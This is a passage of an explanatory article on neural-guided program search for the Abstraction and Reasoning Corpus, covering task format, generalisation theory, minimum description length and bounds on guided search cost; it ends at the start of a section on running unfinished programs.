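# Neural-guided program search on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and what few-example tests show about generalisation

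## ARC tasks and how a program can solve them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids next to altered versions of them. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet published the first set in 2019. He built the puzzles to measure intelligence, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines as how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

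He also suggested solving them with program synthesis, the branch of computer science that tries to generate programs automatically, often from only sample inputs and outputs. An ARC puzzle consists of such samples, so a solver could write the hidden rule as a short program. Because the number of possible programs is enormous, many researchers train a neural network to propose likely ones and use an ordinary search procedure to run and check them. This combination is called neural-guided program search.

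The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced an interactive version built from small games.

### The puzzle format

A grid is a rectangle of cells, anywhere from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The data files store the colours as the digits 0 to 9, so a grid is a list of rows of numbers. A task consists of some demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver doesn't see. The median task has three demonstration pairs, and no task has fewer than two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024, *ARC Prize 2024*). Most tasks have only one test input. Of the candidate ARC-AGI-2 tasks tested on people, 68% had one and 29% had two (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

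The solver must choose the output grid's height and width as well as the colour of every cell. One wrong cell in a 900-cell grid makes the whole answer wrong, and a task with two test inputs counts as solved only if both answers are right. Guessing is impractical because there are so many possible output grids. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) puts the number at 10^900, based on ten possible colours for each of 900 cells.

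Solvers get two attempts at each test input. Chollet's original rules allowed three, to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and accidental errors, and older papers follow that rule. One line of the official dataset page, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, still gives the limit as three, but the page's definition of success and the competition reports use two.

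### The task sets

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the benchmark, divides the tasks by who may see them.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Showing the format and the concepts that tasks rely on; training models |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Researchers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models |
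| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Scoring self-contained competition entries |

Anyone can download the public tasks, so a developer can study them before the test, or they can end up in a model's training data. The hidden sets guard against both, but the semi-private set does so less well than the private one. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the company's servers, so some outsiders may have had access to them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* gives this as the reason for the name. Private tasks never leave the competition machines, where entries run without an internet connection.

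Some published counts differ from this table. Chollet's 2019 paper lists 200 private tasks, while later reports list 100 private tasks and 100 semi-private ones that came into use in mid-2024. Either way, the total for ARC-AGI-1 is 1,000. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues confirms the two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, and the public files contain 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives the same total of 1,360. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists only 400 training tasks, all imported from ARC-AGI-1, and no public evaluation set. The training files mix old tasks with new ones, so 1,000 is the better figure.

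ARC-AGI-2 fixed some faults of ARC-AGI-1. Entrants in a 2020 contest had solved many ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute force, running huge numbers of simple programs without knowing which were promising, and ARC Prize dropped those tasks from the new evaluation sets. New tasks tend to combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape. The developers also made the evaluation sets more similar in difficulty. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so results on one set poorly predicted results on the other. In ARC-AGI-2, average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between the three evaluation sets.

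### Core knowledge

Chollet tried to list the knowledge that ARC tasks assume, drawing on research into core knowledge, the basic concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. A solver needs to group cells that touch or share a colour into objects, and to treat an object as persisting when noise or another object covers part of it. Some tasks look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line drawn to a target by an efficient route. Others involve counting, sorting or comparing, with quantities below about ten. Tasks may also use elementary geometry, including symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

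Chollet acknowledged that this list might be wrong, since what people know innately is an open question in psychology. A more practical difficulty for someone building a solver is that a computer starts with none of these concepts. Either a programmer must write them in by hand or a network must learn them from training tasks.

### Writing the rule as a program

Here is a task much smaller than a typical one:

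```
Demonstration 1    [[1,2],[3,4]]      ->  [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]]
Demonstration 2    [[7,7],[5,5]]      ->  [[7,7,7,7],[5,5,5,5]]
Test input         [[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]  ->  ?
```

Most people will quickly see that each row continues into its own mirror image. To get a computer to find this, a programmer first needs a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose basic operations, called primitives, suit one kind of problem. Five primitives are enough for this task. `hflip` reverses a grid from left to right, and `vflip` reverses it from top to bottom. `hstack` joins two grids side by side, and `vstack` puts one above the other. `colshift` moves the last column to the front. If `x` is the input grid, the rule is `hstack(x, hflip(x))`.

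Program search means trying candidate programs until one reproduces every demonstration pair. For each candidate, the computer substitutes the first demonstration input for `x`, runs the program, and compares the result with the correct output cell by cell. In the candidate just given, `hflip` turns [[1,2],[3,4]] into [[2,1],[4,3]], and `hstack` places that to the right of the original, which yields [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]]. This matches the correct output, so the computer moves on to the second pair. It rejects a candidate that fails on any pair.

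| Candidate | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hflip(x)` | [[2,1],[4,3]]: too narrow | [[7,7],[5,5]]: too narrow | Rejected |
| `hstack(x, x)` | [[1,2,1,2],[3,4,3,4]]: wrong cells | Match | Rejected |
| `hstack(x, hflip(x))` | Match | Match | Kept |
| `hstack(x, colshift(x))` | Match | Match | Kept |

Plain copying, `hstack(x, x)`, passes on the second pair because a row of two equal cells looks the same in a mirror. Only the first pair exposes it. The last row of the table is more worrying. In a grid two columns wide, moving the last column to the front has the same effect as flipping the grid, so both surviving programs fit everything the solver has seen. On the test input, which has three columns, they part ways:

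```
hstack(x, hflip(x))     ->  [[1,2,3,3,2,1],[4,5,6,6,5,4]]
hstack(x, colshift(x))  ->  [[1,2,3,3,1,2],[4,5,6,6,4,5]]
```

A program can therefore pass every available check and still be wrong. Chollet proposed choosing among the programs that fit by simplicity or by how probable each one seems, but warned that the simplest will often fail on the test. Simplicity can't decide between the two programs here, since both use two primitives. A solver with two attempts could submit both answers, but this no longer covers every candidate when three or more programs fit and give different outputs.

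Real ARC tasks can be close to this toy example. In *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) work through an ARC evaluation task whose solution flips the input from left to right, places the result beside the input, and then places a copy of the combined grid beside it. In one experiment they used a DSL with no left-to-right flip, so the program needed a vertical flip and two quarter turns to produce the same effect. The choice of primitives therefore affects how long a program must be, and longer programs are harder to find.

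The five primitives above allow 91 different expressions with at most two levels of nesting, the depth of `hstack(x, hflip(x))`, and 16,836 with at most three. Many of these do the same thing (two flips cancel out), but a naive search runs them all. Practical DSLs are also bigger. The largest one in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (Ouellette, 2024) has 98 primitives.

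The order of the search therefore matters, and one reasonable default is to run short programs before long ones. A proposal model is a trained network meant to improve on this order by taking the task into account. It assigns probabilities to programs or program steps, and the search uses them to choose what to try next. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, Chollet describes this approach as adding the intuition of deep learning to discrete program search.

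Ouellette built such a system, with a network that takes in a demonstration pair and outputs a probability for every primitive at each position in the program. The search multiplies these probabilities to score whole programs, then runs the programs from most to least probable. On the mirror task, suppose the network gives `hstack` a probability of 0.7 as the outer operation, perhaps because the output is twice as wide as the input. With `x` as the first argument, suppose it gives probabilities of 0.6 to `hflip(x)`, 0.3 to `x` and 0.05 to `colshift(x)` as the second. The mirror program then scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, plain copying scores 0.21 and the misleading program scores 0.035, so the search runs the right program first and can stop there.

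In that example, the network saved time, which is the usual reason for using one. It also determined which of the programs that fit the demonstrations was chosen, because the search stopped before it reached `colshift`. Bad probabilities would have slowed the search and might have made it stop at the wrong program. Checking against the demonstrations rules out a program that doesn't fit them, but it can't detect one that fits them by accident.

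The proposal model can also write programs in a general-purpose language instead of a DSL. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write whole candidate programs in Python, which can in principle express any ARC rule. They then ran each candidate and kept only those that matched the demonstrations, as in the table above.

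### Predicting the grid directly

The methods described so far use program induction, in which the solver finds an explicit program that accounts for the demonstrations and runs it on the test input. (This is the computer-science sense of "induction". Philosophers would call it abduction, as Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.) The alternative is direct prediction, which the literature calls transduction. A network takes in the demonstration pairs and the test input together and produces the output grid without first producing a program.

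Induction looks for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) = *y* for every demonstration pair, then computes *f* of the test input. A direct predictor uses the demonstrations and the test input to assign a probability to each possible output grid, and answers with the most probable grid it can find. On the mirror task, the network would take in the three inputs and two outputs as text, one symbol per cell, and write out 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 for the top row and 4, 5, 6, 6, 5, 4 for the bottom one. The answer would not show whether the network had learned mirroring or something that only resembles it on grids of this size.

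Li and colleagues observe that a program search can test whether a program is a plausible solution by running it on the demonstrations, but sometimes it finds no program that fits and has nothing to submit. Direct prediction, they note, always produces an answer but offers no comparable way to check it. They therefore searched for a program first and used direct prediction only when no program fit the demonstrations.

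Many direct predictors also use test-time training, which updates a network's weights on the demonstrations of the task it has to solve. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), the solver makes practice tasks by holding out one demonstration pair at a time as the test. It creates more by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, then trains briefly on the full set. The updated weights are used only for that task.

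Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of these methods generalises in Chollet's sense. Theory can state the conditions under which a rule that fits a few examples should hold for new ones, but not whether ARC tasks meet those conditions. A working system proves that a method can solve certain tasks, but researchers need a controlled comparison, with the training data and network held fixed, to credit the success to program search. Results on hidden tasks are the best protection against memorised answers and hand-coded solutions, but they don't show how a solver got its answers. To find that out, researchers have to examine the rules that solvers use, test the solvers on altered tasks, and compare their mistakes with people's.

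## Why a few examples can test generalisation

Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and distinguishes it from skill, which is how well a system performs a task. A high score on one task is evidence only of skill, because a developer can get one from a system that generalises very little. The developer can program in the knowledge the task requires, or train the system on so much data that most test cases closely resemble something in it. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top professionals. But once the public could play against it, players well below that level found reliable ways to win within days.

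It also matters whether a test case is new to the system's developer. An image classifier that correctly labels a cat photograph outside its training data has generalised in the usual sense, but its developer knew that cats would come up. Chollet wanted to measure developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. If a programmer studies the public ARC tasks and writes a routine for every kind of rule in them, the resulting solver may handle some new tasks, but the programmer will have done much of the generalising.

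### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet put these ideas into mathematics with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He defined the generalisation difficulty of a task as a ratio:

```
GD(T, C, θ)  =  H( Sol(T, θ) | TrainSol(T, C) )  /  H( Sol(T, θ) )
```

*T* is the task, and *θ* (theta) is the level of skill that counts as success. *C*, the curriculum, is the training material the system gets. Sol is the shortest program that reaches *θ* in the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material. *H* is algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest description from which a fixed universal computer could reproduce something. The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the extra information needed to turn TrainSol into Sol, and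 the bottom is the total information in Sol. The ratio is 0 if TrainSol also passes the test, and close to 1 if TrainSol is almost no help in producing Sol.

The mirror task from the previous section gives a rough idea of the numbers if we use its five-primitive language in place of the universal computer. Programs in that language use six symbols (`x` and the five primitives), so each symbol takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The intended rule, `hstack(x, hflip(x))`, has four symbols and takes 10.3 bits. Suppose the only demonstration turns [[1,1],[3,3]] into [[1,1,1,1],[3,3,3,3]]. The shortest program that fits is `hstack(x, x)`, which copies the grid. Inserting `hflip` before the second `x` turns it into the mirror program. Any of three one-input primitives could go in any of three places, so picking one of the nine insertions takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The generalisation difficulty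 is 3.2 / 10.3, or about 0.31. If the demonstration is three columns wide and has no repeated colours, the shortest program that fits is the mirror program itself, and the difficulty is 0.

Nobody can do this calculation for real tasks, because no program can compute *H* in general. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Researchers can put an upper limit on *H* by finding a short program, but they usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Chollet listed the lack of any figure for ARC's generalisation difficulty among the benchmark's weaknesses.

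Generalisation difficulty is one part of his measure of intelligence. Without the weights for different tasks and curricula, the measure is:

```
intelligence  =  average over tasks of  [ skill × GD / (priors + experience) ]
```

Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant information it gains from training. Chollet also calculates generalisation difficulty (GD) relative to the system's starting state, so a task doesn't count as difficult if the developer built in the answer. Under this formula, if two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and training data is more intelligent.

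### The argument

ARC is meant to test for this kind of intelligence without anyone computing these quantities. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Built-in knowledge and training data can both produce high skill, so a test of generalisation has to limit both.
2. Every ARC task has its own rule, so neither the developer nor the system can learn that rule in advance.
3. Each task gives only a few examples of its rule, and the only other knowledge it requires is core knowledge, which Chollet lists explicitly.
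4. A system that succeeds on unseen tasks must therefore have generalised.

Infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of input-output pairs but differ on other inputs, so logic alone can't determine which rule is right. Three examples may therefore seem too few for anyone to generalise from, however intelligent.

Even the five-primitive language leaves plenty of room for error. Of its 91 expressions with at most two levels of nesting, 11 fit the demonstration with the repeated colours, including both copying and mirroring. Further demonstrations narrow the field:

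| Demonstrations, added one at a time | Programs that fit | Different answers for [[1,2,3],[4,5,6]] |
|---|---|---|
| [[1,1],[3,3]] -> [[1,1,1,1],[3,3,3,3]] | 11 | 9 |
| [[1,2],[3,4]] -> [[1,2,2,1],[3,4,4,3]] | 2 | 2 |
| [[5,6,7],[8,9,1]] -> [[5,6,7,7,6,5],[8,9,1,1,9,8]] | 1 | 1 |

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a measure that suits this picture better than Chollet's. Their measure is the information required to generalise well minus the information the training data provide. If all 91 programs are equally likely, picking out the right one takes log₂ 91, or about 6.5 bits. The first demonstration provides 3 of those bits, leaving a difficulty of about 3.5. The difficulty falls to 1 bit after the second demonstration and to 0 after the third.

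Standard learning theory gives only a weak guarantee from three examples. A program that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of inputs will pass *n* randomly drawn demonstrations with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With 91 programs, the chance that at least one this bad passes is at most 91 × (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With three demonstrations, a solver can be 95% sure of ruling out only programs that are wrong on more than about 92% of inputs. Lowering that threshold to 10% would take 72 demonstrations.

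But the people who write ARC tasks choose the demonstrations rather than drawing them at random, so they can pick grids that make the rule clear. The third demonstration in the table alone would have eliminated every wrong program. A solver can benefit from this only if it considers alternatives similar to the ones the task's author had in mind, so the benefit depends on the assumed knowledge.

### Preferring short programs

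Any set of demonstrations has at least one useless explanation, a program that stores each output grid and prints it when the matching input appears. It fits perfectly and has nothing to offer on a new input. The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a reason to reject it. In Ferré's *MADIL* (2025), the total description length of a model *M* and the examples *E* is

```
L(M, E)  =  L(M)  +  L(E | M)
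```

and the best model is the one with the smallest total. *L*(*M*) is the length of the model itself. *L*(*E* | *M*) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. Ferré's code for a raw grid spends log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on each cell, plus a little for the height and width. Storing a 2-by-4 output therefore takes about 27 bits, nearly three times the cost of the mirror program. In an earlier paper, *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), he worked through a real ARC task for which the output grids cost zero bits once the right model was in place, because the model and the inputs determined them completely.

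MDL also allows for imperfect models. After the first two demonstrations in the table, copying is still shorter than mirroring, but it gets four cells of the second output wrong. Correcting a cell takes about 6.3 bits, 3 for its position and 3.3 for its colour. With these corrections, copying takes about 33 bits in total, compared with 10.3 for mirroring.

A short program that fits is unlikely to do so by luck. At most 4,095 programs have codes of 11 bits or fewer, while ten colours can fill a 2-by-4 grid in 100 million ways, so there will almost never be a short program that produces an arbitrary output grid. However, a short program can still fit if it is similar to the right rule but wrong. On the first demonstration alone, copying fits because the output contains two copies of the input, and MDL selects it over mirroring.

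The choice also depends on the language. Suppose a programmer adds a sixth primitive, `mirror`, which does the whole transformation in one step. Each symbol now takes 2.8 bits, so `mirror(x)` takes 5.6 bits and `hstack(x, x)` takes 8.4. Mirroring is now the choice under MDL, although the puzzle and its single demonstration are the same.

Real solvers have the same problem. Alford and colleagues used a language that lacked a left-to-right flip, but they let their system add operations. It found sequences of steps that recurred in tasks it had solved and turned each into a single operation, which made long programs short.

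The length of a rule's shortest description depends on the language used. Theorists sometimes play this down because any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the interpreter's length. That limit is small relative to a very long description, but ARC rules are short, and an interpreter could easily be longer than the rule.

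The list of core knowledge makes the test fair to people, and developers can also use it to choose which concepts their language should express concisely. If task authors think in terms of objects, symmetry and counting, the intended rule should be short in a language with those concepts, and a search that prefers short programs will tend to find it.

Two systems suggest that compression can solve some of the puzzles. Liao and Gu, in *arc agi without pretraining*, fitted a tiny network to each puzzle by compressing its data, with no earlier training. Their method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. Case and Danger's solver has no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress the grids, using hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. These scores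 are too high to be luck, but most tasks remain unsolved, and neither experiment shows how much of the success came from compression and how much from a well-chosen language.

### How new is each rule?

The second premise, that every task has its own rule, is weaker than it sounds, because different rules can share most of their parts. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues treated two tasks as redundant if reviewers judged that a single program would probably solve both. *ARC-AGI-3* has a numerical version of this check, under which two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each solution is 100 lines long and the two share 80 lines, a combined program would need about 120 lines. That is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games would pass as distinct.

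A solver can therefore learn a lot about one task from others. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer's account of a small network trained from scratch, points out that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks after training on many tasks together, but only 20% when trained on each task separately, so more than half of its score depended on other tasks. Some of that difference may come from learning basic facts about grids rather than parts of rules.

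*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) treats the shared concepts as the point of the benchmark. On this account, ARC tests compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar operations in new ways. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion more modest, because a solver could pass by recombining concepts without forming a new one.

Even new combinations may not stay new for long. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent tasks in the ARC format, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, so a hidden test task is likely to closely resemble some of the training tasks, and the model may hardly need to adapt to it. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent this, since the developer needs only public tasks that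 resemble the private ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, though they say they can't measure how much it has helped.

In Chollet's formula, this extra training would count as experience and lower the measured intelligence, but an ARC score isn't corrected for it. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* proposes banning synthetic data for the two static sets, which would restore the original limit on experience. The ban would be hard to enforce for solvers built on large pretrained models, because entrants often don't know everything those models were trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* instead recommends making private tasks deliberately unlike the public ones. That would make a high score better evidence of generalisation, at least until developers worked out what the private tasks were like.

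### Search without intelligence

A solver with unlimited computing power could try every program in order of length and eventually reach the right one, if its language could express it. Case and Danger, following Chollet, note that such a brute-force search would need no intelligence.

In practice, a large part of ARC-AGI-1 rewarded computing power. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly with variations of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that basic brute force could have scored 49% at the time. That estimate is probably too high, because a single solver combining all the entries would also have had to choose which answers to submit.

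In an interview quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), Chollet said that with the right DSL, even very crude program search could solve ARC at human level. But finding the right DSL is a large part of the problem. If someone designs a DSL in which the intended rules are all short, they have already supplied much of the knowledge the solver was supposed to bring, and that knowledge would count as priors in the formula.

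This is why ARC's organisers put so much weight on cost. Competition entries run on fixed hardware with a time limit, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, argues that ARC wouldn't be interesting without efficiency as an explicit goal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

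Chollet's formula divides only by priors and experience and has no term for computation, so a slow, blind search that starts with little knowledge could score as highly intelligent. Limits on computation partly fill this gap, but they generally apply to running a solver and not to training it. The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with four graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. It runs a compressed version of a language model with 176 billion parameters, and the computation used to pretrain that model doesn't count towards the limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85% on the private set under the competition's rules, with a top score of 91.25%. A cap on test-time computation makes blind search an unlikely explanation for such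 scores, but it can't rule out skill that came from training.

The interactive version, *ARC-AGI-3*, measures efficiency differently, by counting the moves an agent makes in a game and comparing them with a human baseline. This penalises trial and error in the game, but not reasoning steps or tool calls between moves. An agent could run an enormous search over possible rules before each move without losing points for it.

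### Grid puzzles and general ability

A solver that generalises to new ARC tasks might still be good only at ARC tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

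Chollet and colleagues report no clear relationship between their 407 human participants' results and their occupation, programming ability or mathematical background. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. The finding suggests that the tasks don't depend on professional training, but a narrow skill at visual puzzles might also be unrelated to people's jobs.

Changing the test is a more direct way to check generalisation. A version of OpenAI's o3 model that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* concludes that models were learning to solve particular kinds of ARC puzzle, since a general reasoning ability should have carried over. But ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so even a system with a general ability could have done much worse on it. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people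 about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

The first results on the interactive games are harder to explain away. In March 2026, leading AI systems had become good at static puzzles but scored below 1% on games that people could solve. Scores are now much higher, and Faisal reports a winning result of 72.56% in that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. But those entries came after the games' release, when developers could prepare for the new format.

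According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Chollet holds that the ability ARC tests is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. If so, failing puzzles that most people find easy is good evidence that a system lacks some general ability. Passing them is weaker evidence that it has the general abilities people have, particularly if its developers had years of public tasks to learn from.

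## How a learned guide changes the cost of search

A proposal model can save search time by moving the right program towards the front of the search order, or waste time by moving it towards the back.

### Blind search

If a language has *b* choices for each step, there are *b^d* possible programs with *d* steps. One of the ARC languages in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* has 34 primitives. Ignoring the arguments of each primitive, that gives 34^4 = 1,336,336 four-step programs, and shorter programs add only another 3%. A computer can run that many small programs, but each further step multiplies the total by 34, which gives about 1.8 trillion programs at eight steps.

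Arguments enlarge the search further, because most operations also need a grid, a colour or a number to work on. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) searched for programs that manipulate lists of numbers. Their language had 34 functions, and they estimated that there were about two million three-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. That works out at roughly 100 choices per step.

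### Trying likely programs first

A best-first search tries programs from most to least probable. If the right program has probability *p*, every program the search tries before it has a probability of at least *p*. The probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so at most 1/*p* programs can have a probability of *p* or more. The search therefore finds the right program within 1/*p* tries.

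Since the probabilities of the steps multiply, the limits for a four-step program in the 34-primitive language are:

| Probability of each right step | Probability of the program | Limit on programs tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.0081 | 123 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 1/34 (no guidance) | 1/1,336,336 | 1,336,336 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 100,000,000 |

A model doesn't need to be very good to help. If it gives each correct step a probability of 0.1, it is only 3.4 times better than chance, but over four steps this cuts the search by a factor of 134. Errors multiply in the same way, so at 0.01 per step, about three times worse than chance, the limit on the number of programs searched rises to 100 million. A search restricted to four-step programs would still finish after trying all 1,336,336 of them. But a solver usually doesn't know how long the right program is, and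 it can waste a lot of time on longer programs that the model rates as more likely.

In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) point out that no search order beats best-first on average, provided the model's probabilities are correct. They also analysed the simpler method of drawing programs at random from the model. A program with probability *p* takes 1/*p* draws to find on average, but it is the right program only a fraction *p* of the time, so it adds *p* × 1/*p* = 1 to the overall average. The average number of draws therefore equals the number of possible programs, which is no better than blind search. Rare programs raise the average because each takes a huge number of draws. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that the best way to draw at random is to choose programs in proportion to the square root of their probability.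 In their small worked example, this reduces the average from infinity to 5.83 draws, compared with 2 tries for best-first search.

The 1/*p* limit assumes that the model gives probabilities to complete programs. Many searches instead build programs step by step and run each partial program in case it is already the answer, so the probabilities add up to 1 at each length. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) proved in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that a search that always extends the most probable partial program may then never reach the right one, even if the right one's probability is well above zero. Suppose a model gives `hflip` a probability of 1/2 as the first step and 1 at every later step. A chain of flips then has a probability of 1/2 at any length, so the search keeps adding flips and never tries a program with a probability of 1/4.

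Their solution, Levin tree search, adapts a 1973 idea of Leonid Levin's, which is to penalise a program for computing time as well as for being improbable. The search always picks the program with the lowest ratio of length to probability, so a chain of flips becomes more expensive as it grows. The guarantee is

```
number of programs the search expands  ≤  length / probability
```

for the right program, where the length counts the empty program at the start. The proof is short. When the search reaches the right program at cost *c*, each program at the tip of a branch has a length of at most *c* times its probability. The probabilities at the tips add up to at most 1, so the lengths add up to at most *c*, and those lengths cover every program the search has expanded. At 0.3 per step, a four-step program has a length of 5 and the limit is 5/0.0081, or 617 programs. This is five times the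 earlier limit but still about 2,000 times better than blind search.

A low probability also guarantees a slow search if programs can be of any length. One such search keeps a list of programs, repeatedly runs the most probable one, and replaces it with its 34 one-step extensions. The probabilities on the list always add up to 1. When a program with a probability of one in 100 million reaches the top, no other program on the list is more probable, so the list must contain at least 100 million programs. Each run lengthens the list by 33, so the search has run at least 3 million programs, more than twice as many as blind search. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proves a similar limit for a version of Levin's rule.

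Since the amount of search depends directly on the model's probabilities, developers can also train a model to minimise it, as *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) does. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search rule to reasoning steps that a language model proposes.

### Cut-offs and mixtures

Many systems save time and memory by discarding unlikely choices. GridCoder 2, an ARC solver, ignores next steps with a probability of 0.01 or less. But a hard cut-off can permanently exclude the right program. If the cut-off keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, it keeps the right program 81% of the time when the program has four steps and 60% of the time when it has ten.

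In *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples*, Vijayakumar, Batra and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a learned guide on 73 text-editing tasks from real customers, with one example per task. An existing search without a neural network solved 67% of them. Pruning that search with DeepCoder-style predictions made it 1.8 times as fast, but it solved only 36% because the pruning removed branches that contained correct programs. Their own system returned to a branch it had skipped if the branch's predicted score was better than those of the programs already found. It solved 68% and was still 1.67 times as fast as the original search.

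DeepCoder can recover from bad predictions. Its network predicts which functions appear anywhere in the program, and the search starts with only the most probable ones, adding more whenever it fails. Suppose it adds them one at a time in a language with 34 functions, and the right program has four steps. If the program uses only the five top-ranked functions, the search tries at most 979 programs. If the program needs the last-ranked function, the search still finds the program eventually, but it may try 9.8 million, seven times as many as a single unguided search using all 34 functions, because it repeats old programs each time it restarts.

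Another safeguard is to mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which treats all choices as equally likely. If half of each program's probability comes from the model and half from the uniform distribution, the limit on how many programs the search must try is at most double the limit for the better of the two. In the table above, the limit for the good model rises from 123 programs to 246, while the limit for the bad one falls from 100 million to about 2.6 million.

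Orseau and colleagues also describe mixing the model with the uniform distribution at each step, for example with weights of 99% and 1%. If the model gives 0.3 to three of the right steps and zero to the fourth, the search would never find the program without mixing, but this mixture sets the limit at about 129,000 programs, a tenth of the limit for blind search. When the model is right at every step, mixing raises the limit by only 4%. Mixing doesn't help if the model gives zero to all four steps, because the limit then exceeds 100 trillion programs. Step-by-step mixing therefore suits a model that makes occasional mistakes. If the model might be wrong about a whole task, the half-and-half mixture is more suitable.

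On 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, 1% mixing reduced the total search from 6.6 million positions to 5.0 million. The hardest levels needed less search and the easy ones slightly more, as one would expect if the model was good on easy levels and overconfident on hard ones.

### Running unfinished programs

The methods so far treat the number of choices and the length of the program as fixed. Execution guidance is meant to make each choice easier. The solver runs the partial program and gives the result to the proposal model, which makes a new prediction for the next step.

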